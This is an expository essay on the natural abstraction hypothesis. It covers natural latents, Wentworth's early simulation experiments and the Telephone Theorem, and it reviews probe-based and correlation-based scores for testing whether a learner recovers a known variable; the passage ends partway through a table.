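# Testing whether learners recover known abstractions in simulated worlds

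## What a natural abstraction is, and how a simulated world could test for one

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a conjecture about why different minds so often end up with the same concepts. Under this hypothesis, most physical systems have short summaries, and a wide range of learners, including human brains and artificial neural networks, come to use roughly the same ones. For example, a star, a gas and a pencil each contain an enormous number of particles, but people need only a handful of quantities to describe each one.

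The idea grew out of work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. People care about trees, cars and each other, and rarely about particular arrangements of atoms. Giving a machine a goal about the things people care about, or finding out which goal it has learned, requires translating between human concepts and the machine's internal variables. If both come from the same small set of abstractions, the translation is much easier.

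In 2021 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, split the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims and proposed an experiment for each. *Abstractability* is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. The experiment is to run a reasonably detailed low-level simulation of something realistic and measure how many dimensions that summary needs. *Human-compatibility* is the claim that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. The experiment uses the same simulation to check whether a person would recognise the summaries it produces. *Convergence* is the claim that many different cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. The experiment is to train a predictor or an agent in a simulated environment with known abstractions,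 then examine its internals for a model built from those abstractions.

Wentworth's plan began with finding practical algorithms for computing information at a distance, because brute force means integrating over every noisy variable in between, which is infeasible for any system of interesting size. The next step was to train learners on the simulated systems and find an efficient way to check whether a learner had picked up a given abstraction. After that, the plan was to prove theorems about which learners acquire which abstractions in which environments. The end product was to be an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that one could place in any environment and that would return the environment's abstractions in a standard format. The final test would be to use it on the real world and see whether it returned familiar objects. Two years later, the plan had produced some small numerical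 experiments but no major test.

The convergence experiment can be run without a thermometer, though, in any world whose high-level variables are known by other means, either from physics or because the builder put them there. Physicists, linguists and machine-learning researchers have run many experiments of this form, most of them for other purposes.

The convergence claim is also the vaguest of the three, because "a wide variety" of architectures could mean nearly anything. The evidence from people is mixed. Children learn a word like "dog" from a few examples, so they must already be mostly able to pick out dogs as a category before they hear the word. Yet academic fields describe the same subject with quite different concepts, even though their members have near-identical brains. There may be a pool of useful abstractions from which different learners draw different sets. Finding the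 expected variable inside one learner supports the existence of such a pool, but is little evidence that all learners would converge on a single set.

### Information at a distance

Some vocabulary makes the claims precise enough to test. The *microstate* of a simulated world is its full low-level state: every spin, cell, pixel or particle position. A *macrovariable* is a quantity with far fewer dimensions that summarises some aspect of the microstate. The *mutual information* between two variables is the number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other,

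$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where the entropy $H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$ measures uncertainty about $X$ and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after one sees $Y$. Independent variables have mutual information zero. A perfect copy of a fair coin flip has one bit of mutual information with the original.

*Information at a distance* is the part of one region's information that helps to predict regions far from it in space or time. The essay *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* makes this the definition of a good summary: choose which variables count as near, and require that the summary $f$ keep everything about the near region that bears on the rest,

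$$P[X_{\text{far}} \mid X_{\text{near}}] = P[X_{\text{far}} \mid f(X_{\text{near}})].$$

An astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat other stars as points, because at that distance only a star's total mass and centre of mass matter. The essay adds a causal version for planning, in which such a summary must also predict the distant effects of intervening on the system.

*The Telephone Theorem* explains why so little information survives over a distance, using the children's game in which a whispered message degrades as it is passed along. Over a long enough chain of noisy steps, the only information that survives is what every step conserves perfectly. This is the information that can be computed exactly from the message before a step and also from the message after it. In a box of elastic balls, for example, chaos soon wipes out information about individual positions and velocities,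 but the total energy and the number of balls stay the same.

### Natural latents

The current definition of a natural abstraction is stricter. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about some observable parts of the world $X_1, \dots, X_n$ but explain them with different latent variables, that is, different hidden quantities in their models. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent $\Lambda$ is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be. It takes two conditions. *Mediation* means that the parts are independent once one knows the latent:

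$$P[X_1,\dots,X_n \mid \Lambda] = \prod_j P[X_j \mid \Lambda].$$

*Redundancy* means that each part on its own is enough to work out the latent, up to a small error $\epsilon$:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_j) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } j.$$

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is the standard example. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same reading, and the molecular details of two well-separated chunks are nearly independent given that reading.

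In their draft of March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell used a looser redundancy condition, which asks only that leaving out any one part lose no information about the latent:

$$P[\Lambda \mid X] = P[\Lambda \mid X_{\bar{j}}] \quad \text{for every } j,$$

where $X_{\bar{j}}$ stands for all the parts except $X_j$. With just two parts the versions nearly coincide, since leaving one out means relying on the other. With many small parts they come far apart. No single atom settles whether an animal is a dog, so over atoms the September condition fails. The March condition holds, but it holds too cheaply, because one could remove a great many atoms and still recognise the dog. Neither version tells an experimenter how large the parts should be, and that choice can decide whether a natural latent exists at all.

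By the central theorem, if one variable mediates between the parts and another is redundant across them, the mediator determines the redundant variable. Intuitively, the parts share information only through the mediator, so anything that can be read off each part separately must also be in the mediator. For two parts with mediation error $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and redundancy error $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, the remaining uncertainty about the redundant variable, given the mediator, is at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$. It follows from the theorem that two natural latents over the same parts are equivalent up to relabelling.

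This gives the convergence claim some mathematical support, but it doesn't show that learners will actually use the natural latent. The theorem covers any mediator Bob might use, including a complete record of $X_1$, which is half the world. If Bob memorised that record, Alice's latent would be a function of it even if he never computed the latent himself. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that because the natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, a predictor with a narrow channel somewhere inside will tend to represent it. This expectation about training needs experimental support.

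### A hundred noisy copies

A toy world illustrates the definitions. A fair coin flip sets a hidden bit. Each of 100 cells receives a copy of the bit, and noise flips each copy independently with probability 0.1. The microstate is the list of 100 cell values, and the hidden bit is the macrovariable of interest.

Mediation holds exactly, because given the bit the cells differ only through independent noise. Redundancy depends on the parts. One cell matches the hidden bit nine times in ten, which leaves $H(0.1) \approx 0.47$ bits of uncertainty, so the cell carries about 0.53 bits about it. With each cell as a separate part, the strict condition fails badly. An identity in *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* adds up the damage:

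$$\sum_j H(\Lambda \mid X_j) = nH(\Lambda) - \sum_j I(X_j;\Lambda),$$

or roughly $100 - 53 = 47$ bits.

If we divide the cells into two halves of 50, a majority vote within either half gets the hidden bit wrong less than once in a trillion worlds, and the remaining uncertainty is about $2 \times 10^{-12}$ bits. The hidden bit is therefore, for all practical purposes, a natural latent over the two halves. Wentworth and Lorell do the same with 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias, splitting them into two batches of 500 because their error bounds get worse as the number of parts grows. In the world of cells, the bound implies that any variable that makes the two halves independent must determine the hidden bit to within a few trillionths of a bit.

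The exact number of ones among the 100 cells also determines the hidden bit almost perfectly, but it fails mediation. Subtracting the number of ones in the left half from the total gives the number in the right half, so the halves still share more than two bits of information given the total. The count's last few digits cause this failure, and the majority, which omits them, passes. Physical summaries such as averages and totals have the same problem when taken to full precision.

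Parity, meaning whether the number of ones is odd or even, is a different sort of macrovariable. It is also a single bit, and anyone with the whole microstate can compute it. But a single cell carries no information about it, and half the cells together carry less than a billionth of a bit. Someone who sees 99 cells can infer the hidden bit and use it to guess the last cell, and so the parity, but the guess is wrong one time in ten. (If the cells were independent fair coins, 99 of them would not help at all.) Knowing the parity also doesn't make the two halves independent, because both still carry information about the hidden bit. Low dimension therefore isn't what makes a summary natural, since the hidden bit and the parity each have one dimension, but only the hidden bit can be recovered from many separate places.

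### The pieces of a test

A test of whether a learner recovers the hidden bit has five parts, and each can produce a misleading result on its own.

The generating rules (the coin flip and the noisy copying) determine what there is to find. The map from world to observations determines what the learner sees, which might be all 100 cells in order, a picture of them, or a single cell. From a single cell, no learner could get more than 0.53 bits of information about the hidden bit, so a poor result would be due to the map.

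The learner is any system that the experimenter fits to the observations, from a few lines of statistics to a large neural network. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, does well here. If the cells are coded as plus and minus one, the first component is an equally weighted sum of all of them and accounts for about 64% of the variance, while each of the other 99 components accounts for less than half a percent. The sign of that sum is the majority vote. A network that reads the cells in order and predicts the next one might not store the sum so exactly. After a run with $d$ more ones than zeros, the odds that the hidden bit is one are $9^d$ to 1, and the best forecast probability that the next cell is a one approaches 0.9 as $d$ grows. A lead of two already brings it to 0.89, so the network's forecast hardly depends on whether the lead is two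 or twenty. An experimenter who looked inside the network for the exact lead might therefore find nothing, even though the network was forecasting almost perfectly.

The result also depends on the readout, the procedure used to find the macrovariable inside the trained learner. One common readout is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the learner's internal activations, fitted to predict the known variable. A linear probe can miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly. It can also succeed without a learner. A probe fitted directly to the 100 raw cells recovers the hidden bit almost every time, so high probe accuracy alone is not evidence that the learner contributed anything.

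Finally, the score turns the match into a number, and it has to allow for harmless relabelling. A network with a unit that switches on when the hidden bit is zero has recovered the bit just as well as a network whose unit switches on when it is one. *Recovery* therefore means a match up to some class of relabellings that the experimenter states in advance. The choice of class, like the choice of baseline, can turn a failure into a success.

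### Planted and derived variables

The hidden bit is a *planted* variable, meaning that the builder samples it first and generates the low-level data from it. Most synthetic-data experiments in machine learning work this way. A synthetic grammar expands a hierarchy of hidden symbols into a string, a synthetic sequence is generated by a hidden state that emits the visible tokens, and a synthetic scene is rendered into pixels from the positions, shapes and colours of its objects. Because the builder planted these variables, the experimenter has an exact label for every example.

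A *derived* variable is one that theory has already identified and that follows from the low-level rules without being programmed in. In a simulated magnet, the programmer specifies the temperature and how neighbouring spins interact, and the overall magnetisation results from the dynamics. Other examples are the energy of a system of particles and the small patterns that travel across the grid in some cellular automata, where every cell updates by the same local rule. Conserved quantities fit the definition of a natural latent especially well. As Wentworth and Lorell note, if part of a system's state persists for a long time while the rest scrambles, the persistent part should be an approximate natural latent between the early state and the late one.

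Some worlds contain both planted abstractions and ones that follow from the rules. In a synthetic sequence, the designer plants the hidden state, but the rules determine what an ideal observer would believe about it, such as the odds of $9^d$ to 1 above.

How much a success shows depends on whether the recovered variable was planted or derived. A person put the planted variable there, in a world built to have a short summary, so recovering it tests whether learning finds such summaries but doesn't test abstractability. Derived variables are better evidence about abstractability because the summary emerges from rules that don't include it. However, they still come from a list that human theorists drew up, so a learner that found an equally good summary missing from the list would be scored as a failure.

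## The first numerical experiments on natural abstractions, 2020 to 2022

Wentworth ran his first numerical experiment in the spring of 2021, after setting out the ideas in a talk the previous December. He strongly expected it to work. The experiment had no planted variable and no learner, and the write-up, *Computing Natural Abstractions*, covers only abstractability, the claim about short summaries.

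### A network of 50,000 variables

Working out exactly what one part of a large network reveals about a distant part is #P-hard in general, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle. Wentworth therefore picked a kind of world in which the calculation reduces to standard matrix algebra. He took 50,000 points in a plane and joined neighbours with a Delaunay triangulation, a common way of covering a plane with triangles. Every edge has a direction, so some of a point's neighbours are its parents, and the point's value is a weighted sum of theirs plus independent Gaussian noise:

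$$X_i = \sum_{j \in \text{parents}(i)} w_{ij} X_j + \varepsilon_i.$$

The weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with variance 2/3. The setup can be pictured as a solid object in a warm bath. The object's small chunks pull elastically on one another while heat jostles them. The plane matters because most pairs of points in it are many steps apart, as in physical space.

Wentworth then chose neighbourhoods of points at random. The first two lay far apart and contained 109 and 129 variables. Call them $A$ and $B$. For Gaussian variables with mean zero, the best prediction of $B$ from $A$ is

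$$E[X_B \mid X_A] = \Sigma_{BA}\,\Sigma_{AA}^{-1}\,X_A,$$

where $\Sigma_{BA}$ contains the covariances between the two neighbourhoods and $\Sigma_{AA}$ the covariances within $A$. The uncertainty left over is the same whatever values $A$ takes, so everything about $A$ that bears on $B$ passes through this product. The size of the summary is therefore the rank of $\Sigma_{BA}$, the number of independent ways in which the two neighbourhoods vary together. It could be as high as 109.

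To measure the rank, Wentworth used a singular value decomposition. This breaks a matrix into separate channels, each of which links one weighted sum of $A$'s variables to one weighted sum of $B$'s. A channel's singular value is its strength, and the rank is the number of channels with a strength above zero. He did the same for the first neighbourhood and a third one. These are the eight largest singular values for each pair:

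| Channel | Neighbourhoods 1 and 2 | Neighbourhoods 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.99 \times 10^{5}$ | $7.50 \times 10^{11}$ |
| 2 | $122$ | $5.88 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 3 | $0.192$ | $2.51 \times 10^{8}$ |
| 4 | $1.03 \times 10^{-3}$ | $2{,}239$ |
| 5 | $2.02 \times 10^{-4}$ | $14.6$ |
| 6 | $1.06 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.53$ |
| 7 | $5.35 \times 10^{-6}$ | $0.102$ |
| 8 | $4.95 \times 10^{-10}$ | $0.018$ |

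Computer arithmetic rarely returns an exact zero, so counting channels requires deciding which small singular values are only rounding error. Wentworth's rule of thumb was to trust singular values down to about a hundred-millionth of the largest, which gives each pair three channels. The most generous count is seven for the first pair and eight for the second, still far fewer than 109.

Wentworth also compared the summaries of neighbourhood 1 computed from the two distant neighbourhoods. The weights in the first channel correlated at about 0.996 between the two decompositions, as did those in the second. The next few correlations were also large, and the rest fell to the level of noise. He concluded that a summary of about three variables works for both distant neighbourhoods, and that two of the three are the same. Other runs gave summaries of two to five dimensions. The method failed mainly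 when two of the randomly chosen neighbourhoods were close together or overlapped.

Wentworth fixed the centre of a neighbourhood and increased its radius. The number of variables on its edge grew, but the size of the summary stayed flat. This is good evidence that the summary isn't just a list of the edge variables, which was possible because a neighbourhood can influence the rest of the network only through them. The edge still limits the exact rank of the covariance. If a set of variables $S$ separates $A$ from $B$, then $\Sigma_{AB} = \Sigma_{AS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{SB}$, so the rank of $\Sigma_{AB}$ can't exceed the size of $S$. A round patch of 110 points has a few dozen on its edge, and nothing about random weights forces the exact rank far below that, so it is probably in the dozens. The summary is short because most channels of correlation weaken almost to zero with distance.

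The nearest thing to a control was a run on Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which any two points are equally likely to be joined. Even the farthest points in these graphs are only a few steps apart, and Wentworth didn't expect them to abstract well. The summaries grew to 10 or 12 variables, and their agreement between vantage points was inconsistent, so locality does seem to help. But the summaries were still short even with almost no distance in the graph, which makes a short summary rather weak evidence that a world is organised the way ours is.

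### Covariance and information

Covariance depends on the units of measurement, so a cutoff on its singular values does too. Suppose $A$ and $B$ each contain two lengths, all with a standard deviation of one metre. The first lengths in $A$ and $B$ have a correlation of 0.01, the second lengths have a correlation of 0.99, and nothing else is related. Recording the first lengths in micrometres and the second in metres gives singular values of $10^{10}$ and 0.99, so Wentworth's rule discards the second as rounding error. This loses 2.8 bits of information and keeps less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

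Canonical correlations avoid this problem. One first rewrites each neighbourhood in terms of uncorrelated variables with unit variance, and then takes the singular values of

$$\Sigma_{AA}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{AB}\,\Sigma_{BB}^{-1/2}.$$

These values, $\rho_1 \ge \rho_2 \ge \dots$, lie between zero and one, and no invertible linear change of variables inside either neighbourhood alters them. For Gaussian variables they also give the mutual information exactly:

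$$I(X_A;X_B) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \log_2\left(1-\rho_i^2\right).$$

An experimenter could then count how many channels are needed to account for, say, 99% of the shared information. Unlike the raw singular values, that count could be compared across pairs of neighbourhoods. The leading singular value for neighbourhoods 1 and 3 is over a million times the one for neighbourhoods 1 and 2, but the table alone doesn't show whether neighbourhood 3 is more closely related to neighbourhood 1 than neighbourhood 2 is, or just contains larger numbers.

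This affects the count of dimensions less than one might fear. Every point adds its own noise, so no weighted sum of a neighbourhood's variables (with weights of unit length) can have a variance near zero. If the noise has unit variance, a rough bound puts the minimum variance of such a sum at a few hundredths. A singular value of 0.001 can then correspond to a canonical correlation of a few hundredths at most, which is negligible information. So "about three" holds for the first pair. For the second pair, the same argument rules out only the channels after the eighth, and the fourth, at 2,239, could carry real information that the cutoff ignored. The summary there has between three and eight dimensions.

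The agreement between vantage points is less secure. A singular vector gives the combination of $A$'s variables that *covaries* most with the distant neighbourhood. Finding the combination that *predicts* it requires multiplying by $\Sigma_{AA}^{-1}$, as in the prediction formula above, and the result can look quite different. For example, if a distant variable copies one variable in $A$, a second variable in $A$ that correlates with the first will also receive weight in the singular vector, although it adds nothing to the prediction. And if a few variables in $A$ have very large variance, they will tend to dominate its covariances with everywhere else, so the leading singular vectors will agree from almost any vantage point. A better test would compute the predictive summary for each distant neighbourhood and correlate those. One reader asked whether principal component analysis of the neighbourhood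 alone would have found the same variables. Wentworth thought it roughly would, provided the neighbourhood was big enough to contain several far-apart chunks, but he reported no comparison.

The weights raise a further doubt. With small weights, noise wipes out all information over a distance, while with large ones the whole network moves together as one giant component. Wentworth thought both cases abstract well for boring reasons, so he set the weights at the boundary between them and argued that a system that abstracts well there should abstract well everywhere. This is a fair argument about weights, but it depends on his having found the boundary. A point in a large triangulation has just under three parents on average, so with weights of variance 2/3 its expected variance is about double a typical parent's. Forty doublings multiply a variance by a trillion, which would account for singular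 values near $10^{12}$. The leading channel in the first pair is also almost 5,000 times as strong as the next. That looks closer to the giant component than to the boundary, though the average variance over random weights can grow even when the variance in most individual networks doesn't.

The experiment also did not include a learner. Wentworth calculated the summaries from a complete description of the network, and there was no known macrovariable to check them against. The result supports abstractability in one mathematically convenient world, but it is not evidence about whether a learner would recover the summaries.

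### From chaos to the Telephone Theorem

Wentworth planned to move on to more realistic worlds, but his September 2021 project update, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021), reported that this plan "ran straight into a brick wall". He had hoped to treat a nonlinear system as linear within each small region, measure something like a Lyapunov exponent there (the rate at which nearby trajectories separate), and deduce which information survives. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they overwhelm any long-range forecast, and Wentworth thought natural abstractions were largely summaries of the information that survives this growth. The method failed on chaotic systems because their trajectories also keep returning close to where they have been before, which measurements within a small region miss.

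A local linear approximation can fail to distinguish a rule that destroys information from one that preserves all of it. Suppose a rule repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point and moves the others up. Someone who reads the number to ten binary digits after 30 steps learns digits 31 to 40 of the starting value and nothing about the first 30. If the rule only doubles the number and drops nothing, the final value always determines the starting value. Both rules have a slope of 2 throughout any small interval that avoids the wrap-around, so a local linear approximation there can't tell them apart.

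David Reber, a reader, objected that chaos needs feedback between variables, which the original network didn't have, and that there were useful intermediate cases, such as linear systems with feedback. He was right about the intermediate cases, but the lack of feedback is a less convincing explanation for the lack of chaos. Unrolling a chaotic system in time gives a network without loops, in which each moment's state depends only on the one before. The original network wasn't chaotic because it lacked nonlinearity.

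With no quick experiments available, Wentworth went back to theory. Physicists already summarise chaotic systems by their conserved quantities, and he looked for a version of that practice that would also cover noisy systems. He found the key condition early, dismissed it as a dead end because it seemed to apply only to deterministic relationships, and returned to it two and a half months later while thinking about Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off the inside of a region from the outside: given the blanket, the two sides are independent. A series of nested blankets forms a chain

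$$M_0 \to M_1 \to M_2 \to \cdots,$$

in which each blanket affects later ones only through the next.

*The Telephone Theorem* concerns what this chain can carry. Define $f_n(M_n) = P[M_0 \mid M_n]$, the forecast about the original message that someone could make from the $n$th blanket. The forecast contains everything that $M_n$ reveals about $M_0$, and in the limit of large $n$ it stops changing:

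$$f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}).$$

The proof is short. Passing a message on can never add information about the original, so $I(M_0;M_n)$ can only fall as $n$ grows. It can't fall below zero, so (if it starts out finite) it settles at some limit. Because the messages form a chain, the loss at each step is

$$I(M_0;M_n) - I(M_0;M_{n+1}) = I(M_0;M_n \mid M_{n+1}),$$

and this must shrink to zero. Far along the chain, then, someone who holds $M_{n+1}$ would learn almost nothing more about $M_0$ from $M_n$, so the two forecasts nearly coincide.

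The phrase "in the limit" matters because some constraints become exact only there. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original and throws the original away, then cuts two new pieces to match each of those, and so on. Each cut has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$. No single string carries the original length reliably for long, but the average over all $2^n$ strings in generation $n$ measures it with error variance $(1-2^{-n})\sigma^2$, which is always below $\sigma^2$. If the original length varied with a standard deviation of $3\sigma$, the average would carry 2.12 bits of information about it after one generation, 1.85 after two and 1.75 after three, levelling off near 1.66. Wentworth suspected that every constraint that becomes exact only in the limit is an average of this kind, but he had no proof.

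The averages of two successive generations are never exactly equal, however far one goes. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, use the general point to correct a common misreading, that only exactly conserved information survives. Their second correction, that the theorem places no limit on the size of $f_n$, is more damaging for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The theorem holds even if every message is a perfect copy of the whole microstate, so the "summary" can be the entire world. Wentworth had cited the theorem in support of low-dimensional summaries, but he later conceded that this step came from intuitions about physics and was arguably false in general. One reader thought the mathematics nearly tautological, saying that if you keep the whole forecast, it stops getting worse at some point. That is a fair description of what the proof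 establishes, though it understates what the theorem does in the string example, where it leads to the average.

The infinite-distance limit also fits everyday abstractions poorly. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but the limit treats it as noise because it doesn't matter in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed that the theory needed to handle finite distances.

Wentworth's other line of work that year concerned the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. Roughly, if many variables are independent given a low-dimensional summary, the theorem restricts them to the exponential family. This class of distributions includes the normal and the Poisson, and is much easier to store in a computer. Wentworth hoped to show that all long-range structure takes this form, and in September 2021 he felt very close to a program that would read in a low-level simulation and return its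 abstractions. His argument later turned out to contain an error, and by 2023 he thought there was an 80% chance that the conjectured form was wrong.

### The experiments that didn't appear

The program had not appeared either. In *The Plan 2022 Update*, Wentworth acknowledged that he had hoped to have efficient algorithms for simulated environments by mid-2022. He and Jeffery Andrade had each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, and it "basically did not work". An attempt to calculate "local" abstractions inside an image-generating network had worked quite well. He hadn't written up either project, so there are no numbers to examine, and outsiders can't tell whether the Game of Life attempts failed because of the algorithm, the definition or the hypothesis.

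In March 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner made it a central complaint that no one had run a major test of the hypothesis, since Wentworth himself regarded it as mostly an empirical claim. They thought ordinary interpretability research, which examines the insides of trained networks, was already making progress on whether different networks learn the same concepts. They also objected that the definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables.

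Wentworth replied that he ran experiments only insofar as he could learn something about the right answer from them. He wrote that he had plenty of informal evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, and that for the details he was still unsure of, it was hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing. He mentioned some simple checks in the summer of 2022 on networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. This is a reasonable way for one person to explore, but it gives everyone else very little evidence to work with. A careful account of the Game of Life failure would probably have been more useful to them than another theorem.

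Chan, Lang and Jenner sketched an experiment of their own, also on MNIST. The experimenter would first train a generative model to estimate the probability of any image, then train a function $\Lambda$ of the image to carry as little information as possible while leaving each of the 784 pixels independent of the others once $\Lambda$ is known. They hoped $\Lambda$ would record the digit and the handwriting style. As a second method, the experimenter would resample the pixels one at a time, each conditional on all the others, for a very long time. If the digit and style stayed the same while everything else changed, the two definitions of an abstraction would agree with each other and with human labels.

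They listed serious problems: a trained model will assign high probability to some images that look nothing like digits, the information terms may be impossible to compute, and the result might be correct but unreadable. Another likely problem is that two adjacent pixels on the edge of a pen stroke stay correlated even given the digit and the style, so $\Lambda$ would have to record a lot of fine detail about strokes. Chan, Lang and Jenner raised the general version of this worry with an extreme case, a world made of unrelated variables that each appear exactly twice. All the information in that world is redundant, but none of it is an abstraction in any interesting sense.

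In *The Pragmascope Idea*, Wentworth proposed comparing learners by matching everything one trained network had learned to what a second had learned, using the narrowest directions in the second network's loss landscape. This would help translate between the two networks without dividing either into concepts. But the method compares learners with each other rather than with a known answer, so two networks that shared a mistake would still match.

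### Resampling as a tool for building test worlds

A designer who wants to train a learner in a world with known natural latents has to check that the world has them. Wentworth and Lorell offered a way to do this in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024). Their method takes the joint distribution of the parts $X_1,\dots,X_n$ and draws a new value $X_i'$ for each part from its distribution conditional on the original values of all the other parts. The set of new values, $X'$, is the candidate latent.

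In the world of a hidden bit and 100 noisy copies, the other 99 cells almost always reveal the bit, so each fresh cell is a new noisy copy of it, and the bit is all that $X$ and $X'$ have in common. For three or more parts, Wentworth and Lorell prove that $X'$ can't be much worse than the best latent available. If some latent satisfies mediation and a strict form of redundancy to within small errors, the errors of $X'$ are at most a weighted sum of those errors, with weights of 9 and 7. The strict form requires each part alone to carry about as much information about the latent as all the parts together. The bounds are loose, but they imply that if the errors of $X'$ are large enough, no good natural latent exists.

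They tried this on a hidden number drawn from a standard normal distribution and 24 measurements of it, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5. The hidden number satisfies mediation perfectly, but a single measurement gives 2.139 bits less information about it than all 24 together. For $X'$ the shortfall was 2.131 bits and the mediation error was 0.001 bits. By the theorem, no latent in this world can have both errors below about 0.13 bits. As with the 100 noisy cells, single measurements are too small to serve as parts under the strict condition, but here grouping them only partly helps. With three groups of eight, one group still falls 0.78 bits short of the whole, and taking more measurements doesn't close the gap, because the whole always has three times as much data as each group. Under the looser condition, which leaves out one measurement at a time, the error is only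 0.03 bits.

One of the method's developers told a reader that it was mainly useful for ruling out better latents, for example when designing a toy environment with known natural latents "in which to train some system". For a real network, he expected people to find a promising internal signal by any means they liked and then test it against the two conditions. The toy environment was hypothetical, and neither *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* nor the 2021 project update reports a trained learner. Readers' comments under *The Plan 2025 Update* don't mention one either, although several debate the programme's progress and two complain that it jumps from a few toy cases to a general theory of concepts. Wentworth and Lorell may have done a run that they never published, as happened with the Game of Life, but there is no known result from the programme itself for the convergence experiment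 that Wentworth proposed in 2021.

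## How to judge that a learner has recovered a known variable

Before running the convergence experiment, researchers have to decide what counts as finding the known variable inside the learner. The weakest standard is that the learner's internal state contains the information. A stricter standard might require that a simple readout can extract it, or that a single internal coordinate carries that variable and no other. Other strict standards require that changing the stored value changes the learner's behaviour in the right way, or that the learner relies on the variable in tasks it wasn't trained for. Each standard can give a wrong answer, and a learner that meets one can easily fail another.

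### Information and readouts

Write $A$ for the learner's internal activations, $X$ for its observations and $Z$ for the known variable. If $Z$ takes a finite number of values, the information is present when $I(Z;A)$ is close to $H(Z)$. This is hard to calculate directly, so experimenters train a probe to predict $Z$ from $A$ and test it on new worlds. If the probe's average loss there is $\ell$ bits (measured as cross-entropy), then

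$$I(Z;A) \ge H(Z) - \ell.$$

A low score from a powerful, well-trained probe suggests that the learner has discarded the variable. A high score is only weak evidence that the learner has recovered it, because $I(Z;A)$ can't exceed $I(Z;X)$, so the raw observations contain at least as much information about the variable. A network that only scrambled the 100 noisy cells and passed them on would get a perfect score, even for the parity.

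Most experimenters therefore use only a linear probe. For a continuous variable the score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\operatorname{Var}(Z)},$$

which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average.

Take a box of gas whose energy $E$ and particle number $N$ are independent with equal variance $\sigma^2$, and a learner that stores $E+N$ and $E-N$. Half the sum of these is $E$ and half their difference is $N$, so a linear probe recovers both exactly and $R^2 = 1$. Yet neither stored quantity is the energy. The correlation of each with $E$ is only

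$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2 \cdot \sigma^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71.$$

Linear $R^2$ can also be too low. Suppose $E$ is standard normal and the learner stores $E^3$. Nothing is lost, since a cube root gets the energy back. But with angle brackets for averages, a linear probe scores

$$R^2 = \frac{\langle E^4 \rangle^2}{\langle E^2 \rangle \langle E^6 \rangle} = \frac{3^2}{1 \times 15} = 0.6.$$

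A linear probe for a particle's kinetic energy can score zero on a learner that stores the particle's velocity perfectly, even though kinetic energy is proportional to the square of velocity. This happens if the particle moves along a line and is equally likely to go either way at any given speed, because velocity and its square then have zero correlation.

A more flexible probe would fix both cases, but it might also do the work that the experimenter wants to credit to the learner. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, suggest plotting the probe's loss against its capacity, such as the depth of a decision tree. The lowest point on the curve gives an *informativeness* score. The area between the curve and that lowest loss gives an *explicitness* score:

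$$\text{explicitness} = 1 - \frac{\text{area}}{\tfrac{1}{2}(\kappa_{\max}-\kappa_{\min})(\ell_{\text{base}}-\ell_{\text{best}})},$$

where $\kappa$ is capacity, $\ell_{\text{base}}$ is the loss from guessing the average and $\ell_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest loss possible. The score is 1 if the simplest probe already does as well as any other.

Their results also show why it's risky to compare learners of different sizes. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on images with seven known factors. With 10 internal variables, the autoencoder scored 0.99 for informativeness and 0.72 for explicitness, and with 500 it scored 1.0 and 0.93. They don't find this surprising, since a linear probe on 500 variables has many more weights to fit. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead combines accuracy and effort in one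 measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe.

### One coordinate per variable

The usual measure of whether single coordinates match single variables is the *mean correlation coefficient*, or MCC. The experimenter correlates every internal coordinate $c_i$ with every known variable $z_j$, chooses the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the largest total, and takes the average:

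$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{K}\max_{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left|\operatorname{corr}(c_{\pi(j)}, z_j)\right|.$$

*Disentanglement* and *completeness* start from a probe instead. Let $R_{ij}$ be the share of coordinate $i$ in the prediction of variable $j$, and let $P_{ij} = R_{ij}/\sum_k R_{ik}$. With $K$ variables and $L$ coordinates, the scores are

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}, \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_{i} R_{ij}\log_L R_{ij}.$$

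Disentanglement is 1 for a coordinate that helps predict only one variable, and 0 for one that helps predict all the variables equally. Completeness is 1 for a variable that only one coordinate helps predict. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) applies these scores to the features that interpretability methods extract for known concepts.

For independent, standard normal $E$ and $N$, the scores come out as follows:

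| Learner stores | Linear $R^2$ | MCC | MCC with rank correlation | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
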